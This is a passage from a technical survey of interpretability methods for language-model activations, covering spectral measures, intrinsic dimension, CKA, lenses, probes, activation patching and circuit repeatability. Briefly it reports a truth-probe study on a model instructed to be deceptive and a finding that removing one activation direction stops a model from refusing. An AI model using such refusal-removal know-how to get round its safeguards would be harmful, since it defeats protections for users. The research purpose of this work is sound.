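### Spectral measures

Spectral measures estimate how many directions the rows of Z occupy. The researcher subtracts the average row from every row and computes the covariance matrix

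C = ZᵀZ / (N − 1)

Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λd give the variance of the data along d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. The ordinary rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is of little use here, since noise and rounding errors make almost every eigenvalue slightly positive. Effective rank instead weighs each direction by its share of the variance, qᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λd):

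effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. The effective rank is exactly k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one direction holds nearly all the variance.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same entropy formula to the singular values σᵢ of Z, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues when the data are centred.

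RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + ε

The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁷, keeps the logarithm finite. A third measure, the participation ratio, needs no logarithm:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Suppose the data vary in only two directions, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Their shares of the variance are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 and an effective rank of 1.38. The singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and RankMe is 1.75. The participation ratio is 100/82, or 1.22. A value of 1.75 in one paper and 1.38 in another can therefore describe the same data.

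The gap widens when many directions each have a little variance. The table adds a second hypothetical case, in which one direction accounts for half the variance and the rest is split equally among 100 others.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 9 and 1 | Half the variance in one direction, half spread over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank | 1.38 | 20 |
| RankMe (centred data) | 1.75 | 89 |

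Taking square roots gives small directions more weight, while squaring, as in the participation ratio, gives them less. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, notes that effective rank and the participation ratio often agree on the trend but can differ in size when the spectrum has a heavy tail.

"Effective rank" and "RankMe" can each refer to either of two formulas. Roy and Vetterli introduced "effective rank" in 2007 using singular values, and Garrido and colleagues call that quantity RankMe. Wang uses "effective rank" for the eigenvalue version. Li and colleagues also compute the eigenvalue version but call it RankMe. In the two-direction example, Li and colleagues' RankMe would be 1.38.

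Matrix entropy belongs to the same family. Skean and colleagues compute it from the matrix ZZᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of rows and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ. If qᵢ is again each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy of order α is

S_α = ln(Σ qᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. For data with a mean of zero, exp(S₁) is the effective rank and exp(S₂) is the participation ratio. Skean and colleagues also state a theorem that the singular-value version of effective rank cannot exceed exp(S₁), but the inequality runs the other way. In the two-direction example, the singular-value version is 1.75 and exp(S₁) is 1.38. Their proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set adds up to 1, then treats each rescaled eigenvalue as the square of its rescaled singular value, which is generally false.

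The choice of formula can determine whether the measurement is useful on a real model. In the middle layer of an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang measured an effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024 and a RankMe of 120. A few extremely large values, called "massive activations", had concentrated 99.5% of the variance in one direction. If the other 1,023 directions shared the remaining 0.5% equally, taking square roots, as RankMe does, would cut the dominant direction's share to about 31%, which explains why RankMe is so much higher. An effective rank of 1.06 can barely fall further, so it cannot register a collapse. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309.

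Centring also affects the result, and the original RankMe leaves it out. Suppose all the points in the two-direction data are shifted along the weaker direction until the squared length of their mean is 8. Their spread around the mean doesn't change, but the uncentred calculation adds 8 to the smaller eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues are then 9, and RankMe rises from 1.75 to 2.

A rise in any of these numbers means that the vectors spread more evenly over more directions, which does not by itself show that the model is better or worse. Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe to choose among image models trained without labels. They found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method. In language models, according to Wang, damage can raise or lower these measures.

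Variance is also a poor guide to which directions a task needs. Li and colleagues tested this with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0% normally and 96.6% after they removed the ten directions with the highest variance, but only 15.5% when they kept just those ten.

The same team also reports how fast the eigenvalues shrink, which they measure by fitting a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). The exponent α is unrelated to the order of the entropy above. A larger α means that fewer directions dominate. Unlike effective rank, α does not depend on the model's width, which helps when comparing models of different sizes.

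All these measurements depend on the text as well as the model. Skean and colleagues ran altered passages through Pythia-410M and computed the entropy of the tokens within each prompt. Repeating words from the passage lowered the entropy in the middle layers. Random tokens raised it, mainly in the first few layers, and so did longer prompts. Entropy also varies by layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B it starts high at the first layer, drops sharply, then rises to a peak around layer 27. A researcher comparing two checkpoints therefore has to keep the text, the layer and the number of rows the same.

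### Intrinsic dimension

Spectral measures such as effective rank count the straight directions along which points vary. Points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, although the angle alone is enough to locate each one. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points to try to recover the smaller value, which is 1 for the circle.

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN. It uses only two distances for each point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. In D dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the Dth power of its radius. If the points are equally dense throughout the neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds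 a number m when the nearest neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius r₂/m, and the probability of that is m^(−D). It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an average of 1/D, so for n points the estimate is

D = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

An average log ratio of 0.5 gives two dimensions, and an average of 0.1 gives ten. The more dimensions there are, the closer the two distances tend to be.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this estimator to six models. In all of them, the intrinsic dimension started at a moderate value and peaked in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) links this rise to the distances between vectors, which grow as the vectors pass through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and raises the estimate.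 For example, if r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 1.5 for every point, the estimate is 2.5 dimensions, and adding 2 to both distances raises it to 6.5. A higher estimate may therefore reflect growing distances between tokens more than vectors that represent more independent properties of the text.

The estimate also depends on scale. A narrow ribbon is two-dimensional at distances smaller than its width but close to one-dimensional at much larger ones. TwoNN works at the smallest scale available and assumes density is constant there, as *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) notes. A later estimator, GRIDE, can use more distant neighbours. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used it on 5,436 captions and computed 12 estimates, doubling the neighbour's rank each time.

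Researchers can also estimate the dimension around each token separately. *Less is More* (2025) removes duplicate vectors (which would make r₁ zero), finds each token's nearest neighbours, typically 128 of them, and applies TwoNN to that group alone. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a set of dialogues, its average dimension on new dialogues from the same set fell by 1.19 standard deviations, compared with a shift of about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. In a tiny model learning modular addition, the dimension fell as the model began to solve problems outside its training data. In an emotion-recognition task, it fell at first, then rose as the model overfitted. A falling dimension tended to accompany improvement in these experiments, whereas researchers usually interpret a falling rank in RankMe as a sign of trouble.

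### Similarity between layers and between models

A simple way to compare layers is to measure the angle between a token's vector before and after each one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports these angles for Pythia-410M. The first and last layers turned the vectors by close to 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, most middle layers made small turns of similar size, roughly 26 degrees. The remaining 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Deeper models turned the vectors less at each layer, approximately in inverse proportion to their depth. An angle threshold for calling a layer "idle" that suits a 24-layer model would therefore be too high for a 48-layer model.

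Curvature measures how sharply the path formed by a prompt's activation vectors turns from token to token. At a single layer, the researcher subtracts each token's vector from the next token's, measures the angle between consecutive differences and averages the angles over the prompt.

Angles like these require both vectors to use the same coordinates. Two separately trained models do not share coordinates, and they may not even have the same width. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the problem with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations between examples. The researcher runs both models on the same n examples and centres the activations to get two matrices, X and Y. The products XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of examples, as each model represents them. Both are n × n, however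 wide the models are. Treating each as one long vector, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, which simplifies to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two models arrange the examples in the same way.

Rotating one model's activations or reordering its neurons doesn't change CKA, because every dot product stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change CKA either, but stretching some directions more than others does. For example, if X has variances of 9 and 1 and Y is the same data rescaled to variances of 1 and 1, CKA is 10/√(82 × 2), or 0.78.

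Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, ignores stretching and would give these two a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is a weakness. They prove that any index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives all representations the same score once they have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. They also note that the directions with the largest variance tend to be similar across networks trained from different starting weights, so their scale carries information. But CKA, like effective rank, can differ between models that behave identically.

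CKA can compare models of different widths, but wide models can look alike by chance. For two unrelated sets of n random Gaussian vectors with d dimensions, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 10,000 examples, that is 0.09 for a width of 1,000 and 0.29 for a width of 4,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the examples 200 times and recomputing the score each time to find what scores arise by chance.

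The examples also have to match one to one. Different tokenisers split the same text in different places, so comparing models from two families usually means matching words or passages instead of tokens. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that a high score does not show which features the models share.

### Three lenses

The measurements so far describe the arrangement of vectors and give no hint of what any vector represents. A lens translates one vector, h, into a ranked list of tokens by feeding it to the model's own output step. All three common lenses have the form

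lens(h) = softmax(W norm(A h + b))

where W is the output matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. They differ only in A and b.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves activations unchanged by setting A to the identity matrix and b to zero. It needs the output matrix and the final normalisation but no training. It assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer, and its output is often meaningless in early layers.

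The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) learns a separate A and b for each layer, trained to bring the lens's probabilities close to those of the model's final prediction. This requires no labeled data. However, A is large. A lens for a stream with 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million parameters, and a researcher may want several lenses in every layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* restricts A to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which reduces the count to about 0.5 million. On GPT-2 Small, the reduced lens agreed with the full one on the top token 89% of the time at the last layer and 70% on average over all layers.

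The tuned lens's training target also has a side effect. Because the lens learns to predict the final output, it can "skip ahead" and show the answer at a layer where the model has only reached an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens avoids this by measuring what a vector does to the output. Its source is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's vector at position t′. The lens uses the average

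J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Setting A to J_ℓ and b to zero gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Computing the average requires backpropagation through the model, but only once per checkpoint. *U-Space* (2026), which used the lens to study uncertainty, notes that the average does not depend on the task.

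What the averaging preserves is less obvious. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average Jacobian can be unlike any of the Jacobians that went into it. For a direction v of length 1, they split its effect into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

A direction's score is the product of three factors. The first, a(v), is the average size of its effect on the final layer. The other two, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of that effect that remain after averaging over later token positions (ρ_τ) and over different contexts (ρ_c). A direction with an effect of 2.0 and fractions of 0.5 and 0.8 would score 0.8. A direction that pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and equally hard the opposite way in the other half scores zero, although it affects the output in every context. A concept's absence from the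 lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

Variance does not appear in this formula. In the two-direction example, the direction with an eigenvalue of 1 could have the entire effect on the output. The Jacobian lens would pick it out, while a spectral measure would give it little weight. Ostrow and colleagues prove in general that a direction the lens selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. When they tested the theory on open models, the lens's directions had more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions did.

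Other tools go beyond single words. An activation oracle, for instance, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Probes

A lens can only return words in the model's vocabulary. To test for a property of the researcher's choosing, such as whether a statement is true, the usual tool is a probe. A linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to fit activations with known labels, and the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples that it has not seen. The weights can also help to locate a property. Dalvi and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, used them to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept.

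Probes need labels because nothing in the activations marks one direction as "truth" and another as "sentence length". Each probe therefore tests only for the property its labels describe.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples proves very little. Given 1,000 labelled vectors from a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. This follows from a 1965 theorem by Cover, which Garrido and colleagues also use to argue that higher-rank representations should be easier to classify.

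Testing on new examples removes most of this problem, but the same words tend to occur in both the training and test sets. A probe for parts of speech could therefore do well by memorising each word's usual label. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called the control task. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "run" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent such arbitrary labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

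A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe reaches 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while another reaches 95% and 70%. The second is less accurate but gives better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech, since its selectivity is 25 points and the first probe's is 5. Simple linear probes tend to be more selective than larger probes, which have more capacity to memorise. Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property.

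### What each measurement requires

A measurement is strictly activation-only if someone could compute it from saved vectors, without access to the model. The spectral measures, intrinsic dimension, angles and CKA qualify. Probes qualify only if labels come with the vectors. The three lenses do not qualify because they use the output matrix, and the Jacobian lens also needs gradients from the full model.

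Some measurements can be interpreted only by comparison with a reference. Wang's healthy fine-tuned models had an effective rank of about 175 at the last layer, but nobody could have told from that number alone that they were healthy. None of the measurements describes a whole model directly, so researchers either repeat them at every layer or use the last layer to represent the others.

| Measurement | Labels | Gradients through the model | Model weights | Reference model or run | What one result describes | Strictly activation-only |
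|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, RankMe, participation ratio | No | No | No | To interpret the result | One layer, over many tokens or prompts | Yes |
| Matrix entropy | No | No | No | To interpret the result | One prompt or a set of prompts, at one layer | Yes |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN, GRIDE) | No | No | No | To interpret the result | One layer; the local version, one token and its neighbours | Yes |
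| Angle between neighbouring layers | No | No | No | To interpret the result | One token, across two layers | Yes |
| Curvature | No | No | No | To interpret the result | One prompt at one layer | Yes |
| CKA | No | No | No | A second layer or model, on the same examples | A pair of layers | Yes |
| Logit lens | No | No | Output matrix and final normalisation | No | One token at one layer | No |
| Tuned lens | No; the model's predictions serve as targets | No; training changes only the lens | Output matrix and final normalisation | No | One token at one layer | No |
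| Jacobian lens | No | Yes, once per checkpoint | All layers from the chosen one onwards | No | One token at one layer | No |
| Probe | Yes | No; training changes only the probe | No | No, but a control task helps | One token or prompt at one layer | Yes, apart from the labels |

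## Whether information found in activations is used by the model

A probe can read a property perfectly from activations that have no effect on the model's output. Very small networks show how this happens and why a single intervention can also mislead.

### Two networks with identical recordings

Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that copy them, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output is y = h₁. A probe on h₂ recovers x₂ without error, but x₂ doesn't affect the output because h₂ isn't connected to it.

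If x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input in the dataset, the probe on h₂ also predicts the output perfectly. A second network that differs only in its last step, y = h₂, has the same h₁, h₂ and y as the first on every input in this dataset, so any measurement computed from the recordings gives the same result for both. An intervention distinguishes the two networks. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and a researcher sets h₂ to 0, the first network still outputs 1, while the second outputs 0.

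A researcher could also tell the two networks apart by finding inputs on which x₁ and x₂ differ. But when both hidden units copy the same input, no such inputs exist, and the researcher has to intervene or inspect the weights. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) gives the general result, which goes back to Judea Pearl's work on causation, that observational data do not in general determine what an intervention would do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions to interpretability, placing activation logging and probing on the lowest rung (association) and patching and ablation on the next (intervention).

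### Mechanisms that a single ablation misses

Ablation, like patching, can miss a part when another part does the same job. Suppose two hidden units copy the same input x, so that h₁ = x and h₃ = x, and the output is y = max(h₁, h₃). When x = 1, setting either unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0.

Copying a 1 into h₁ when x is 0 reveals h₁'s role, since the output becomes max(1, 0) = 1. If the network computed the minimum instead, this test would miss h₁'s role, but ablating h₁ alone would reveal it. A researcher who doesn't know how the parts combine therefore needs to run both tests or ablate parts in groups. Testing groups takes many more runs, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

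Real models can also have backup components, which are normally dormant and become active when another component is ablated (McGrath and colleagues, cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). A probe would have found the redundant copy in h₃ of the max network, but a dormant backup may not show up in recordings of ordinary runs.

### Effects that the intervention creates

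Researchers can also make the opposite error and find an effect in a place that the model does not normally use. This can happen when they patch one direction of an activation vector instead of the whole vector. A common way to find the direction is distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units, a, b and c. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2b + c, which always equals x. Unit a is not connected to the output, and unit b is connected but always 0, so x reaches the output only through c.

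Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that weights a and b equally. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), a difference of (4, 0, 4). The part along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, although the patch never changed c. The difference in a, which normally has no effect on the output, changed b from 0 to 2, a value b never takes in normal use.

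The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The researchers trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP block to encode which of the two names comes first. Earlier circuit work had found no significant contribution from this block. Patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, while patching all the block's hidden activations increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. Such parts are easy to find because the matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it maps at least three quarters of them to zero. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

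Makelov and colleagues extend the argument to repairs by showing that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, a small change that researchers make to a weight matrix to alter a fact. Such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the matrix stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence about where the fault was.

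Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. They note that the patch in GPT-2's MLP block changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's team had argued that the logit difference is the better measure, because three components that each shift it by half would together change the answer.

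Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they get the correct output of 5 when they patch along c alone, but only 1.8 after they remove the disconnected part of c. The output falls only because they leave the shortened vector at less than unit length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. Because this network has only one output, every direction that affects that output becomes the same direction after the removal, so the network cannot show whether the test works. The stronger evidence is from GPT-2, where patching the whole block had no comparable effect.

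In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Suppose that changing the input changes a two-number state by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two numbers. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The extra effect comes from changing the second number, which stays the same when the input changes.

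Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards larger effects. In six models of up to about a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along the directions it learned had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The learned directions mostly had small effects at those sites, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

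They then changed only the training objective. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state must have exactly the same effect as changing the input. Directions trained there with cross-entropy had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times that size in fourteen models, while directions trained to match the correct effect came within a median of 3% of it. A learned direction therefore needs to be compared with whole-state patching at the same site, which requires no training.

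### A truth probe and its features

Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that probes had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the information mattered. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked whether, when a probe's direction does affect behaviour, the probe's weights can be used to identify the features responsible.

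Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was told to be deceptive and asked whether factual statements were true or false. An existing type of probe, applied to layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from the residual stream changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole had a causal effect on them.

A sparse autoencoder then split the activations into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked these in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's and by the size of the gradient of the True/False logit difference with respect to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Finally, the researchers ablated sets of 16 features.

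| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as ablating those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Inactivity does not explain the smaller effect on answers, because ablating the probe-aligned features removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length, against 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. The best set was also selected using the probe, but the selection accounted for how active each feature was. The probe was therefore useful for finding features that affect answers, but its weights alone were not enough to identify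 them.

Changing the model's answers also did not make them more accurate. On 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The effect did not grow steadily with the number of features. Ablating 96 of them changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features shifted answers in the opposite direction. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

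### Mismatches in both directions

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. It also adds a "CLS" token, which it uses to compute its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten objects in simple images, and it made no errors. They trained probes to predict the count from single tokens' activations at each layer. They also copied activations for the same kinds of token from the model's run on one image into its run on another.

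In one experiment, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first image into the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although A was present in both. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Yet probes could not accurately read the count from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. The researchers saw the same patterns in the 20 pairs of images they checked.

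Part of the mismatch in the middle layers arises because the probe had to predict the exact count, while the patch only had to change the answer. Copying a token from an image of three objects into an image of one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the token carried a rough count. Object tokens have no influence at the very end because only the CLS token feeds the classifier. The reason for the middle-layer CLS result is less clear. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing the count from the object tokens into the CLS token. If so, later layers could undo a patch to the CLS token alone, much as h₃ makes up for the loss of h₁ in the max network.

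In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found mismatches in language models that also handle images. For each model, they computed a direction that separates text from visual input, then removed it while the model worked on text-only questions. In one task, "navigate", the model had to determine whether a series of moves leads back to the start. In the control task, it had to evaluate logical expressions.

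In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 cut accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the control task by 5.6. A probe that used only the activation along this direction also told the two tasks apart perfectly at that layer, but the tasks use such different words that random directions separated them almost as well. A probe on the full activation vector was perfect at all 32 layers, so the probe results alone could not have singled out layer 5.

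BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, showed a different pattern. A probe along the understanding route's direction reached 73% accuracy at layer 27, well above random directions, but removing the direction had no significant selective effect on spatial reasoning. Removing 16 directions reduced performance more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7). The information was readable, but the researchers could not isolate a part of it that only spatial reasoning needed.

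The reverse occurred in Qwen3-VL-8B, where removing the text–image direction had a larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions. Yet a probe along the text–image direction told the two tasks apart only 54.0% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for probes along random directions. The probe and intervention results differ partly because they tested different things, since the tasks can be told apart by vocabulary alone.

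Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation questions alone, to control for vocabulary. These probes predicted whether the endpoint lay ahead of the start or behind it. The probe for Emu3 was 90.4% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer, while Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 has the information but does not use it. But this probe worked best at the embedding layer, before the model could have done much computation, so it may have relied on simple cues in the wording rather than on an endpoint the model had computed.

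### Where probe and patch agree

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of 0s and 1s that behaved like tosses of a biased coin. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on only two numbers, the count of 1s and the length of the sequence. Linear probes recovered both numbers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

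The team then patched a small learned subspace from one prompt into another with a different count in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows what share of the logit difference between the candidate answers each patch restored. Results were weaker on the second task, keybinding.

| Task and layer | Whole vector | Learned subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, layer 24 | 0.887 | 0.880 | −0.047 |
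| Coin tosses, layer 26 | 0.928 | 0.854 | −0.051 |
| Keybinding, layer 24 | 0.510 | 0.254 | 0.008 |
| Keybinding, layer 26 | 0.756 | 0.338 | 0.015 |

The learned subspace never did better than the whole vector, so these results show no sign of the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. In keybinding, the learned subspace accounted for only about half of the whole vector's effect. The coin task is a favourable case, because a model can hardly predict well without using the count.

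### When prediction is enough

Detecting a fault, or choosing which runs to examine first, requires only a correlation that holds on the data in question. In the two-input network, h₂ is a perfect warning signal for the output as long as x₁ and x₂ agree. It becomes useless on inputs where they vary independently, and this change cannot be detected from h₂ alone. Someone who relies on such a signal therefore has to keep checking it against known outcomes, but does not need to know its cause. However, h₂ does not explain the output, and changing h₂ to repair a fault has no effect.

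Steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while a model writes, show that repair often fails. In the best-known success, recounted in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found that one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and that removing it stops a model from refusing. The same paper measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. The angle was near 0° for the format of an answer but about 83°, or nearly perpendicular, for hallucination.

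Other studies also found that a direction that works for probing may not work for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best probing direction was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 tested combinations. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes predicted how models behaved in chain-of-thought reasoning, but steering along a single probe direction did not turn one type of behaviour into another in 11,556 generations, and did no better than steering along random directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment that tried to repair outputs more directly. Its author could read from the activations whether an answer would be correct, and tried seven ways of turning this into a steering direction, but the outputs did not change in the intended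 direction.

The link between reading information from activations and controlling the output can also differ from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover a concept's category in all four models tested. But in Qwen3 14B the directions often had only weak control over the model's word predictions, while two Llama models scored relatively well on both recovery and control.

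Probes can still save work when the goal is a causal explanation. Zhang and colleagues recommend running them across all layers first, because they take little compute, and starting the more compute-intensive interventions where a probe along the candidate direction is informative. They also advise against stopping if the first intervention fails. In Chameleon-30B, they first estimated the text–image direction without running real images through the model, and removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they estimated it again from real images, removing it in the middle layers cut accuracy on the navigation task by 33.6 points and left the control task almost unchanged.

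## Repeatability tests of circuits

A circuit can pass an intervention test and still depend on how the researchers searched for it. In 2026 several groups repeated the search after changing the prompts, the attribution method, the ablation or the size of the components. They also checked whether circuits for different tasks differ.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measuring whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts appear in it across different examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

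The study used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part of the model and kept the highest-scoring 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

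They did this with whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 in total per model) and again with single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG (which averages gradients) and relevance patching (which modifies the backward pass).

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average loss from ablating each of the other circuits, measured on 200 held-out examples. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 50 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 49 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

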